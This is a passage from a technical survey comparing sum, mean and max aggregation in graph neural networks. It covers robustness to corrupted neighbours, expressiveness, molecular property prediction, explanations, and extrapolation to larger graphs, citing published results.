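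Zhang and colleagues also added points. Adding 100 lowered accuracy to 80.3 percent when the points had to stay fairly close to the object, and to 75.1 percent when they could be farther away. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, added a single point to every test cloud, the one farthest from the origin in the whole dataset. A simple network with max aggregation lost 20.1 percentage points of accuracy, and one with mean aggregation lost 2.0.

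Their theory explains the difference. A change in the input can move the max by at most √d times the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets, where d is the number of channels. When one point is added to a set of n points, that distance is the gap between the new point and its nearest neighbour, however large n is. For the mean, the corresponding limit is the new point's average distance from the others divided by n + 1, which shrinks as the set grows. A larger neighbourhood therefore reduces the effect of one bad member under the mean, but not under the max.

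The ranking reversed when Nikolentzos and Skianis added noise to every word vector in a set of film reviews. Max lost 4.8 percentage points and the mean lost 13.6. The noise ranged from 0 to 0.2, so averaging couldn't cancel it. Noise centred on zero might have favoured the mean.

### One bad neighbour

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. For an aggregator t and n messages X, it is

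ε* = min { m/n : sup ‖t(X) − t(X̃)‖ = ∞ },

where X̃ ranges over all versions of X with m messages replaced. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, point out that one corrupted neighbour is enough for the sum, the mean or the max. All three have a breakdown point of 1/n, which approaches zero as the neighbourhood grows.

The medoid is much harder to corrupt. It is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others, and its breakdown point approaches 0.5. With a single channel it is a median:

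| Messages | Sum | Mean | Max | Medoid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A hundred copies of each | 150 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 replaced by 1,000 | 1,001 | 200.2 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 replaced by −1,000 | −999 | −199.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Max passes the test on the number of neighbours in the second row but fails the test on one bad neighbour in the third. The last row shows that a single message can raise the max without limit, but lowering it without limit requires control of every neighbour. In the infection task, one contact falsely marked as sick can cause a false alarm, but no number of contacts falsely marked as healthy can hide a sick contact whose record is correct.

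The breakdown point ignores the limits that real messages usually have. If every message lies between 0 and 1, ten bad neighbours can raise a sum by up to 10 but a max by at most 1. A single bad neighbour may be enough to cause the whole increase in the max.

Geisler and colleagues wanted an aggregator that resists false edges added by an attacker. The medoid itself jumps from one message to another, which makes training difficult, so they designed a smooth version, the Soft Medoid. It is a weighted average in which the weight of message xᵢ is proportional to

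exp( −(1/T) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ ).

Messages far from the rest receive almost no weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows, it approaches the mean. The breakdown point is provably ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n at every finite temperature. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) gives the same figure for the Soft Median, a related aggregator used in a defence for larger graphs.

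The Soft Medoid was tested on Cora ML, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations. For each correctly classified paper, the test computed how many edges an attacker could add or delete without changing the prediction. These certificates apply to a smoothed version of each neural network, which combines predictions from many randomly altered copies of the graph.

| Network | Added edges tolerated, on average | Deleted edges tolerated, on average | Accuracy of the original network (%) |
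|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 1 | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0 |

Even the ordinary network tolerated far more deletions than additions, as the point-cloud networks often did. None of the networks compared used max, so the only argument against max here is its breakdown point.

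Diffusion gives each node extra weighted edges to more distant nodes. On its own, it hardly improved the certificates, but it helps the Soft Medoid at nodes with few neighbours. If a node aggregates only two messages and one is false, no aggregator can distinguish it from the true one.

Following the majority also gives the wrong answer for some tasks. A person with one sick contact and nine healthy ones receives one message of 1 and nine of 0. The medoid is 0, so the network misses the infection. The max is 1, which is correct, though it would also be 1 if the record of that one contact were false.

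## Neighbourhoods and molecules in which the count matters

In the infection task, one sick contact has the same effect as ten, so max aggregation loses nothing by discarding the number of sick contacts. But a molecule's weight depends almost entirely on how many atoms of each kind it contains. Xu and colleagues worked out what each aggregator discards, which a very small example can show.

Suppose node v has one green and one red neighbour, and node w has one green and two red. Each green neighbour sends the message g, and each red neighbour sends r. A second copy of r doesn't change the maximum in any channel, so max aggregation gives the same vector for both nodes, whatever message function the network has learned. Sum aggregation gives g + r for v and g + 2r for w, which differ unless r is zero.

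### How a sum can record every count

Adding up raw features can't always tell neighbourhoods apart. Five neighbours with the feature 1 have the same total as two neighbours with the features 2 and 3. Xu and colleagues use this example to show that the totals stay equal even if the features are first multiplied by learned weights and passed through a rectifier. Since all the features are positive, each channel either scales them all by the same factor or sets them all to zero.

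The message function therefore has to encode the features before the network adds them. Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable encoding exists under two conditions. If the possible features form a countable set (one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on) and the multisets have bounded size, then there is a function f for which

h(X) = Σ f(x), summed over all x in X,

is different for every multiset X. Moreover, any function g of such multisets has the form g(X) = φ(Σ f(x)) for some φ.

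The proof encodes the counts as digits. Each possible feature x has its own number Z(x), N is larger than the size of any multiset, and f(x) = N^(−Z(x)). With N = 10, green numbered 1 and red numbered 2, a green neighbour sends 0.1 and a red one sends 0.01. The total is 0.11 for v and 0.12 for w, and a node with three green and five red neighbours would have 0.35. The max is 0.1 in all three cases. The second part of the result follows because the total identifies the multiset, so φ can map each total to the answer for its multiset.

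This proof requires both conditions. If a node could have ten red neighbours, they would sum to 0.10, the same as one green neighbour. The real numbers can't all be put in a numbered list, so the proof doesn't cover continuous features, a case Xu and colleagues leave open. It does cover chemical elements, because there are finitely many of them.

The digit encoding works for the proof but would be a poor design, because a hundred kinds of neighbour would need a hundred decimal digits and an ordinary floating-point number holds about 16. It is easier to give each kind its own channel. If a green neighbour sends (1, 0) and a red one sends (0, 1), the sum counts each kind, giving (1, 1) for v and (1, 2) for w. The max is (1, 1) for both, so it identifies which kinds are present but not how many there are of each.

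### From neighbourhoods to whole graphs

To extend the argument to whole graphs, Xu and colleagues compared graph neural networks with the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a 1968 procedure for checking whether two graphs have different structures. Each node starts with a label that represents its features. In every round, it gets a new label determined by its old label and the multiset of its neighbours' labels, and different combinations always get different labels. If the two graphs' collections of labels ever differ, the graphs are different.

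The test cannot distinguish some graphs, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two separate triangles of the same kind of node. Every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours, so all the labels stay equal in every round.

Xu and colleagues prove that a message-passing network can't separate any pair of graphs that the test fails to separate. A network with enough layers can match the test if its aggregation, update and readout are all injective, meaning that they never give the same output for two different inputs. GIN, which Xu and colleagues designed to meet this requirement, computes

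h′ᵥ = MLP( (1 + ε) · hᵥ + Σ hᵤ ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v, MLP is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer, and ε is a number that keeps the node's own vector distinguishable from its neighbours'.

They then tested GIN on nine sets of graphs, replacing its sum with a mean or a max. The table gives accuracies in percent for the version with ε = 0.

| Dataset | Graphs | Node features | Sum | Mean | Max |
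|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | All equal | 92.4 | 50.0 | Not run |
| REDDIT-MULTI5K | 5,000 | All equal | 57.5 | 20.0 | Not run |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | Number of neighbours | 80.2 | 79.2 | Not run |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | Number of neighbours | 75.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | Number of neighbours | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | Categories | 82.7 | 80.9 | 77.8 |
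| MUTAG | 188 | Categories | 89.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | Categories | 76.2 | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| PTC | 344 | Categories | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 |

These were leading results in 2018 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the two Reddit rows still illustrate the theory. Each graph is an online discussion, with users as nodes and an edge wherever one user replied to another, and the task is to identify the community it came from. All nodes start with the same vector. The average of identical vectors is that vector, so after any number of layers all nodes in all discussions still share one vector. The mean network therefore performs at chance, with two classes in one dataset and five in the other. Xu and colleagues didn't have enough GPU memory to run max on these datasets, but by the same reasoning it would also perform at chance.

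The other rows are weaker evidence. On MUTAG, accuracy varied by about 6 points from one part of the data to another, as much as the gap between the aggregators. Xu and colleagues also reported each network at the training epoch with the best cross-validation accuracy, which inflates all of their scores. Max falls most clearly behind sum on NCI1, by 4.9 points with a spread below 2. Training accuracy tests the theory more directly, and the sum networks fitted the training data almost perfectly while mean and max networks often couldn't.

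### Adding the number of neighbours as a feature

One fix is to give each node its degree, the number of its neighbours, as an input feature. In principle this is enough for mean aggregation, because the mean multiplied by the degree is the sum. With one channel per colour, v has a mean of (½, ½) and a degree of 2, so its sum is (1, 1), and w has a mean of (⅓, ⅔) and a degree of 3, so its sum is (1, 2).

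Max aggregation doesn't benefit in the same way. With the degree added, it can separate v from w, but it still can't separate a node with two green neighbours and one red from a node with one green and two red. Both have degree 3 and max (1, 1). The degree gives the number of messages and the max gives the kinds, but together they don't determine how many there are of each kind.

Adding degrees to the input helps only partly, even for the mean. When Xu and colleagues did this with the Reddit data, the mean network reached 71.2 percent accuracy on the two-class task and 41.3 percent on the five-class task, still far behind sum. Some of the gap may arise because a network with rectifiers can't multiply two of its inputs exactly and has to learn an approximation.

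### What sum networks cannot compute

In *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Grohe (2021) summarised the prevailing view that summation is more expressive than max or mean. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023) corrected this view in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*. They point out that the earlier proof lets the network depend on the size of the graph, so larger graphs may need a different network. The proof also concerns only whether a network can separate two graphs, not whether it can compute a given function of them.

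Rosenbluth and colleagues' counterexample is a star graph whose centre has k neighbours, all with the same feature c, and should output c. Mean and max aggregation give c directly. Sum aggregation gives k times c and, if each neighbour also sends a 1, the number k. The network must then divide to recover c, but a ReLU network can only compute functions made of finitely many linear pieces. It can approximate division over a limited range of k and c, but becomes inaccurate outside that range. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that for any sum network and any error bound, there are values of k and c for which the network's error exceeds the bound.

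They also trained networks on 10,000 stars with k and c up to 100 and tested them on values up to 1,000. Mean and max coincide on these stars, so they did not run max separately. The mean network's relative error stayed below 0.0001. With 500 neighbours, the sum network's relative error was about 1, no better than always answering zero, even for values of c that had occurred in training.

The objection does not apply if the features have a fixed range, say from 0 to 1. One sum network can then approximate a given mean or max network on graphs of every size. For max, the network can extend the cap from the infection task. It divides the range into ten steps of 0.1 and gives each step its own channel, in which every message contributes the part of the step that it covers. The update function caps each channel's total at 0.1 and adds up the ten results. A single message of 0.85 fills eight steps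 and half of the ninth, which gives 0.85. A thousand such messages fill the ninth step completely and give 0.9. The error never exceeds 0.1, however many neighbours there are, but reducing it to 0.01 takes a hundred channels. In Rosenbluth and colleagues' construction for deeper networks, the size grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Mixing aggregators can achieve more than sum alone, even if all features are equal. Suppose a centre has k neighbours, each connected to the same c outer nodes, and the centre should output c. A layer with sum aggregation counts each neighbour's connections, and a second layer with max passes that count to the centre unchanged. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that no network with only sum layers can approximate this function for all k and c.

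### Three logics for three aggregators

Logicians have since described what each aggregator can compute in terms of the statements it can check about a node. Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, give an exact match for graphs of any fixed size:

| Aggregator | Matching logic | Example of a statement it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Modal logic | Some contact is sick |
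| Mean | Ratio modal logic | At least 30 percent of contacts are sick |
| Sum | Graded modal logic | At least three contacts are sick |

Statements can be nested, as in "at least three contacts have a sick contact". On graphs of a fixed size, each logic in the table can express everything the one above it can, and more. For example, "some contact" means the same as "more than 0 percent of contacts". If nobody can have more than 20 contacts, we can replace "at least 30 percent" with a finite list of cases, such as at least one sick contact out of three or at least two out of six. Without a limit on the number of contacts, the list would be infinite.

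The order can change if a single network has to work on graphs of all sizes. Schönherr and Lutz then place mean below max, at least for properties that a standard background logic can define and for networks with continuous update functions and a simple threshold at the end. One sick contact among n gives a mean of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, and a continuous function can't map all such values to a definite "yes" and zero to a definite "no". A threshold on the final output can still separate them, so the network can express "some contact is sick", but not "some contact has only vaccinated contacts", which combines "some" with "all".

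Hauke and Wałęga (2026), in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, find that expressiveness increases from max to mean to sum for graphs of all sizes, the same order as for graphs of a fixed size. They assume that every feature is 0 or 1 and allow any update function. The update function can therefore divide one total by another to turn a sum into a mean, which removes the obstacle in the star example. If each update is only a linear function followed by a rectifier, it is not known whether sum networks can do everything that mean networks can, but Hauke and Wałęga conjecture that they can't.

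Under every set of assumptions in these results, max networks can't count, so they can't express "at least three neighbours". The expressive power of sum networks depends on whether the features are bounded, whether the graphs are bounded, and which update functions the network may use. According to Hauke and Wałęga, even with unrestricted update functions, no network that sums over neighbours can recognise every node that has fewer neighbours than one of its neighbours.

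### Solubility and molecular weight

Molecules offer a practical test because chemists know how size affects many of their properties. In their second experiment, Baldassarre and Azizpour trained networks with three to five layers to predict how well organic compounds dissolve in water, using the measured solubilities of about 1,000 molecules. Networks that used sum or mean for every aggregation step were as accurate as an earlier model. The researchers report that max "performed much worse, probably due to the nature of the task", but they give no error figures for it.

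The mean did well even though it discards absolute counts, so max's poor result doesn't show that solubility depends on a count. Max also loses the proportion of each kind of atom, which the mean keeps and which may be what matters here. Oxygen–hydrogen (OH) groups make a molecule more soluble and carbon chains make it less so, and the balance between them depends on proportion as much as number. Baldassarre and Azizpour also changed the aggregation over neighbours and the readout together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes caused max's poor result.

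Schweidtmann, Rittig and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Pooling Functions in Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, varied only the readout. Their networks always summed over neighbours, then took the sum, mean or max over all atoms. The first task was to predict the molecular weight of alkanes, which have n carbon atoms and 2n + 2 hydrogen atoms. Each node was a carbon atom whose only feature was the number of hydrogens attached to it. The training molecules had at most 30 carbons, and a separate test used larger molecules with up to 60.

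With a sum readout, the average error was 0.06 g/mol on test molecules of up to 30 carbons and 6.5 g/mol on the larger ones. With max, the errors were 31 and 213 g/mol. The max readout is identical for unbranched chains of ten and sixty carbons, although they weigh about 142 and 844 g/mol. This is because a carbon's vector after three layers depends only on atoms up to three bonds away, and the shorter chain already contains every kind of surroundings found in the longer one. Branched alkanes have more varied surroundings, which probably gave the network some information about size.

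The mean had a surprisingly low error of 0.7 g/mol on molecules with up to 30 carbons, but the error rose to 63 g/mol on larger ones. An average can reveal the size of an alkane because the number of hydrogens per carbon is 2 + 2/n, where n is the number of carbons. But between 30 and 60 carbons, the weight doubles while this average falls only from 2.067 to 2.033. A network that has learned to infer size from the average within the training range therefore has little information about size beyond that range. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that an ordinary test set, drawn from the same range as the training data, can hide a bad choice of readout.

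They then used QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules with properties from quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained two networks on molecules with up to eight heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) and tested them on molecules with nine. The networks were a standard design and MXMNet, which also uses the distances and angles between atoms. The table shows average errors on the nine-atom molecules, in electronvolts.

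| Property | Network | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | Standard | 0.029 | 0.366 | 0.313 |
| Atomisation energy at 0 K | Standard | 1.37 | 8.08 | 8.10 |
| Atomisation energy at 0 K | MXMNet | 0.027 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | Standard | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | MXMNet | 0.227 | 0.069 | 0.074 |
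| Gap to the lowest unoccupied orbital | MXMNet | 0.390 | 0.119 | 0.126 |

The first two properties grow with the size of the molecule. Atomisation energy is the energy needed to break all the bonds, so every bond adds to it. A molecule of N atoms that don't all lie on a line can vibrate in 3N − 6 independent ways, and each adds to the zero-point energy. The sum readout was far better for such properties with both networks.

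The energy of the highest occupied orbital and the gap between it and the lowest unoccupied orbital don't simply grow with molecule size. For both properties, the sum readout more than tripled MXMNet's error compared with mean or max on molecules larger than those it had trained on, the reverse of the alkane result. Each extra atom adds a term to the sum, and the network has to cancel the resulting increase because the property doesn't increase with it. On molecules of the sizes used in training, the three readouts were much closer, with errors between 0.046 and 0.055 for the highest occupied orbital. For the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital, sum did about as well as the others even on the larger molecules.

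Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend using sum for properties that depend on molecular size and comparing all three readouts for other properties. Leaving the choice to training didn't work as well. With the standard network, the learned readout Set2Set had an error of 9.61 for atomisation energy on the nine-atom molecules, higher than that of any fixed readout.

### Explaining a count

If max aggregation discards a count, an explanation can't attribute any effect on the prediction to that count. Suppose the nodes v and w from before have one channel per colour and the score is 2 × green + 3 × red. Under max, both nodes score 5. LRP gives 2 to the green neighbour and 3 to a red one, or 1.5 to each of w's two red neighbours if they share the credit equally. Shapley values give the same even split. A reader can count the red neighbours in the explanation, but that number comes from the graph.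 With one red neighbour or fifty, the prediction would be the same and the credit for red would add up to 3.

Under sum, v scores 5 and w scores 8, and each red neighbour receives a credit of 3. The total credit for red now grows with the number of red neighbours because the prediction does too.

In Baldassarre and Azizpour's explanations of solubility, many atoms and bonds each raise or lower the prediction slightly. For 4-hexylresorcinol, the network predicted a log solubility of −2.59, close to the measured −2.54. LRP assigned negative relevance to the long hydrocarbon chain and positive relevance to the two OH groups, as chemists would expect. For glucose, which is much more soluble (predicted 0.74, measured 0.67), the main negative contribution came from the oxygen atom in the ring. Under max aggregation, a second identical chain carbon would add nothing to the total.

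They also checked one such explanation by altering a molecule step by step. The relevance scores showed which atoms and bonds mattered most, but deleting these automatically could produce a chemically impossible structure, so they used knowledge of chemistry to find changes that left a valid molecule. They turned single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and then removed oxygen atoms, and the predicted solubility fell. This is a single hand-made example, but in this kind of test a sum should respond to each removal, while a max might not respond until the last oxygen of its kind was gone.

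Even under sum, attributions to individual inputs express a count awkwardly. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that if edges have no features, or all have the same ones, neither gradients nor relevance reach them, although the connection's existence alone may be important. The nodes in the Reddit graphs are all alike too, so an explanation can give every neighbour an equal share but can't directly show that a node has more than a certain number of neighbours.

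Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, examined individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the node vectors. For each neuron, they searched for a logical description of the nodes where it is active, combining simple conditions, such as a node's degree or type, with "and", "or" and "not". They scored each description by how much the nodes it matches overlap with the nodes where the neuron is active, and by how much of the neuron's total activity falls on the matching nodes.

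One of their networks, a three-layer GIN with sum aggregation, was trained on IMDB-BINARY. Each graph shows an actor's collaborators and the films they share, and the network classifies the genre as action or romance. Almost all the active neurons responded to degree. Neuron 21 was active for nodes with at most seven neighbours and contributed strongly to the action class, while neuron 12 was active for nodes with at most five and contributed to romance. Many of these descriptions had a perfect score of 1. In a graph convolutional network trained on REDDIT-BINARY, neuron 20 was active above a certain degree. This makes sense for separating question-and-answer threads from discussions, because the host of a question-and-answer session gets many replies.

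The search can only find descriptions in the vocabulary that the researchers supply, which included degree here. If degree is one of the input features, as it was in Xu and colleagues' IMDB tests, a neuron may also copy it from the input instead of computing it by aggregation. Xuanyuan and colleagues didn't train a max network for comparison. But if all nodes start with equal features, max gives the centre of a star the same vector with five neighbours as with seven, in every layer, so no neuron could be active for one and inactive for the other.

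## Training on small inputs and testing on larger ones

The networks that predicted alkane weights were trained on molecules of up to 30 carbon atoms and tested on molecules of up to 60. Several groups have studied this kind of size shift on artificial tasks, where they know exactly how the correct answer changes as the input grows.

### When a larger input counts as the same input

Levin and colleagues begin by deciding which large inputs are equivalent to a given small one. A network f is compatible with that decision if its output stays the same when we rewrite a small input as an equivalent larger one. For a set of n numbers, this means

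f(x₁, …, xₙ, 0, …, 0) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) for zero-padding,

f(x₁, …, xₙ, x₁, …, xₙ, …) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) for duplication.

Which equivalence makes sense depends on the task. A bill's total stays the same if we add lines with a price of zero, but doubles if we copy every line. A group's average height stays the same if we add an identical twin of each person, but falls if we add people with a height of zero.

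Compatibility promises little by itself, because a large test input is almost never an exact copy of a small training input. Levin and colleagues therefore also require continuity, so that inputs close to each other give outputs close to each other, whatever their sizes. They call a network with both properties transferable. The strongest version is Lipschitz continuity, where the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The three aggregators compare as follows:

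| Aggregator | Zero-padding | Duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Transferable if a zero element sends a zero message | Incompatible |
| Mean | Incompatible | Transferable |
| Max | Incompatible | Compatible, and transferable if distance means the largest displacement of any element |

The condition on max matters because moving one element can change the max a lot while hardly changing the average, so two sets can be almost identical in average displacement and still have very different maxima. The largest displacement between them is the distance that element moved, and the change in the max is in proportion to it. In the earlier test with growing sets of normal draws, the max network's output drifted while the mean network's settled because such sets resemble each other on average but their extremes keep moving outwards.

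### A population statistic and a largest distance

Levin and colleagues then trained networks of each kind on two tasks. In one, each input was a set of points in 32 dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance was 1 in every direction except one, where it was 1 + λ. λ varied from set to set between 0 and 1. The network had to predict the distribution's mutual information, a measure of the statistical dependence between coordinates. The researchers trained the networks on half of 2,048 sets of 500 points each, then tested them on sets of up to 4,500 points.

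The sum, mean and max networks made similar predictions for sets of 500 points. For sets of 4,500, the sum network's outputs were far too large. The mean network had the lowest error, followed by the max network, and the order was the same on three related tasks.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one channel records each point's squared position along the special direction. Its mean is about 1 + λ for a set of any size, which is what the network needs. Its sum is about 500(1 + λ) in training and 4,500(1 + λ) in the largest test, so the second function receives a number nine times too large. Max produces a smaller error. With λ = 0, the largest position along the special direction averages about 3.04 among 500 points and 3.65 among 4,500. A max network that had learned to infer the variance from 500 points would therefore estimate λ at roughly 0.45 for the larger set.

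In the other task, the points of each set lay on a circle in the plane, with a random centre and a radius between 0 and 1. The network had to predict the largest distance of any point from the origin. It trained on sets of 20 points and was tested on sets of up to 200. Max was very accurate at both sizes, mean came second, and sum again gave outputs far too large.

Mean aggregation probably did better in this test than it would on arbitrary sets. All the points lie on a circle, so their average position gives the centre, and their average squared distance from the origin then gives the radius. The largest distance from the origin is roughly the distance to the centre plus the radius, so a mean network can compute it without finding the furthest point. If the sets had been irregular clouds with a few outliers, these averages would not have determined the answer.

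Levin and colleagues conclude that a network should stay unchanged under the same enlargements as its target and be continuous with respect to the same distance. In practice, the aggregator should respond to a growing input as the correct answer does.

### What the learned parts can't make up for

Training often fails to correct a badly chosen aggregator outside the training range, even though the functions before and after it are neural networks that can approximate almost anything. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain why in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They proved that the output of a two-layer network with rectifiers approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps.

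Suppose such a network has learned y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2. If the network continues in a straight line from there, it predicts 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 at x = 5, where the correct answer is 25.

Ordinary networks behave similarly. Xu and colleagues trained networks on over 2,000 combinations of data and settings, and followed each network's predictions outwards from the training data in 5,000 random directions. They fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. In more than 96 percent of cases, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was above 0.99.

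Networks with rectifiers can therefore extrapolate a linear function, but only if the training data cover enough directions. When one input was constant or always positive during training, the networks often failed even on linear targets. For non-linear targets, Xu and colleagues proposed building the non-linear step into the architecture, so that the learned parts only have to learn linear functions. In a graph neural network, the aggregator and the readout are natural places for that step.

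### Maximum degree

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. The correct answer is a sum over neighbours followed by a max over nodes. Here are the results for two small graphs if each neighbour sends a 1 and the learned functions pass every value on unchanged:

| Over neighbours, then over nodes | Star with five leaves | Ring of five nodes |
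|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answer | 5 | 2 |
| Sum, then max | 5 | 2 |
| Sum, then sum | 10 | 10 |
| Max, then max | 1 | 1 |
| Max, then sum | 6 | 5 |

Neither aggregator is right for both steps, because using sum in both gives twice the number of edges and using max in both gives 1 for any graph that has an edge.

A sum readout could still approximate the answer by using a steep function. If the network raised each node's degree to the tenth power, summed the results and took the tenth root, it would get almost exactly 5 for the star and about 2.35 for the ring. But tenth powers are far from linear, so a network with rectifiers could approximate them only within the range of degrees in its training data.

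In the experiments, the training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs 50 to 100. Networks with a max readout extrapolated well, but those with a sum readout did not. The max readout did well after training on trees, complete graphs or varied random graphs, but worse after training on rings, ladders or graphs where every node had four neighbours. Within each of the last three families, all but the very smallest graphs have the same maximum degree, so the training data don't show how the answer should change.

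### Shortest paths

The other graph task was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes when each edge has a length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, starts with a distance of 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. It then repeats one update at every node v:

d′ᵥ = min { dᵤ + wᵤᵥ : u ∈ N(v) },

where dᵤ is the current distance of neighbour u from the source and wᵤᵥ is the length of the edge between them. (The source itself keeps its distance of 0.) Suppose v has three neighbours at distances 2, 5 and 4, joined to it by edges of length 6, 1 and 3. The routes through them have lengths 8, 6 and 7, so v's new distance is 6. A fourth neighbour that offers a route of length 14 changes nothing.

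A graph layer with min aggregation has the same form as this update, so its message function only has to add two numbers, which is a linear operation. With sum aggregation, the same three messages would total 21, and the fourth would raise the total to 35. The learned functions would have to compute a minimum to recover the 6, and that operation isn't linear.

Xu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths between 1 and 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths of up to 10. Min aggregation extrapolated well and sum did not. Even with min, errors were higher when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

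The minimum of a set of numbers is the maximum of their negatives with the sign reversed, so a network with max aggregation could follow Bellman–Ford if its messages could be negative. If a rectifier removes negative values before aggregation, the message might instead be 20 − (dᵤ + wᵤᵥ). The messages for the three routes are then 12, 14 and 13, and subtracting the maximum from 20 gives the correct 6. But this works only if the shortest route is no longer than 20, a limit the network would have to learn from its training data.

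### Letting the network choose

Since the best aggregator differs from task to task, and even from step to step, Ko, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Pool in Graph Neural Networks for Extrapolation*, made it something that the network learns. For messages m₁ to mₙ in one channel, their function is

(1 / n^q) · (|m₁|^p + … + |mₙ|^p)^(1/p),

with p and q adjusted during training. With q = 0, this is the p-norm that Baldassarre and Azizpour discussed for explanations, which runs from the sum at p = 1 towards the max as p grows. For positive messages, it also approaches the min as p falls towards minus infinity. Setting both p and q to 1 gives the mean. The formula breaks down at p = 0, which makes it hard for training to move from a positive p to a negative one. Ko and colleagues therefore use a positive p in half of the channels and a negative p in the other half, and let a linear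 layer combine them.

On the maximum-degree task, the learned function approximated a sum over neighbours followed by a max over nodes. Its error was between 1.9 and 3.4 percent on several kinds of large graph, but 30.7 percent on large ladders. A fixed sum followed by a fixed max had an error of at most 0.1 percent on every kind.

In the shortest-path task, each network had to predict the distances of nodes within three steps of the target. The table gives the average absolute errors on large test graphs.

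| Test graphs | Sum | Mean | Max | Learned | Min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, all edges equally likely | 1.323 | 1.316 | 0.762 | 0.332 | 0.141 |
| Expander | Not reported | Not reported | 0.334 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Barabási–Albert | Not reported | Not reported | 1.268 | 0.546 | 0.275 |
| Ladder | Not reported | Not reported | 3.400 | 1.217 | 0.701 |
| Tree | Not reported | Not reported | 4.584 | 1.579 | 1.057 |
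| Four neighbours per node | Not reported | Not reported | 5.178 | 1.911 | 1.188 |

Min was best throughout, and the learned function came second. Max did better than sum and mean on the random graphs, perhaps because it can imitate min over a limited range, as just described. Even min had errors of about 1 on trees and on graphs with four neighbours per node. These graphs have few alternative routes, so their shortest paths are probably longer than those in training.

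When p is finite, the result can also depend on the number of neighbours. Ko and colleagues limit p to between −50 and 50. If the route through each of a hundred neighbours has length 6, the formula with q = 0 gives 5.47 instead of 6 when p = −50, and 3.79 when p = −10. A suitable q can correct this, but the network has to learn it.

The learned function is most useful when none of the standard aggregators suits the task. In one task on sets, the network had to estimate the average of a normal distribution from a sample and a prior guess. This is close to a plain average, and mean had an error of 1.9 percent, compared with 119 for max, 135 for sum and 1.5 for the learned function. In another, the network had to compute the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a variance, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for a sample of size n. The errors were 134 percent for mean, 121 for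 max and 391 for sum, all worse than the 100 percent from always outputting zero. The learned function's error was 0.7 percent.

The choice of tasks partly explains some of these successes. For example, the learned function can exactly reproduce the formulas for two of the graph tasks with p = −1. But it also did well on a variance estimate that it can't express exactly, with an error of 3.1 percent against 40.8 percent for the best competitor. On ordinary classification of proteins and chemical compounds, where size shift wasn't the issue, using it in two existing networks raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

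### Guarantees for graphs of any size

Experiments can only test a limited range of sizes. But *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with min aggregation can learn shortest paths from a few small graphs and then compute them on graphs of any size.

Their simplest case is a one-layer network with five learned parameters and a training set of eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these graphs, then on any graph its output for one Bellman–Ford update lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the correct value. With ε = 0.1, training errors below 0.005 guarantee an output between 44.9 and 55.1 when the correct value is 50, however many neighbours the node has.

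Eight tiny graphs are enough because the min handles everything that depends on neighbourhood size. The learned message function processes one neighbour at a time, so if it adds distances and edge lengths correctly for one neighbour, it does so for a thousand, and the min still selects a single route. With sum aggregation, small errors in a thousand messages would add up.

For networks with several layers, Nerem and colleagues penalise every nonzero weight. A three-layer network whose message and update functions have two layers each needs only 15 nonzero weights to carry out three Bellman–Ford updates. The training graphs include some that no network with fewer nonzero weights can solve. A network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore implement the algorithm, with a relative error proportional to how far its loss is above that minimum.

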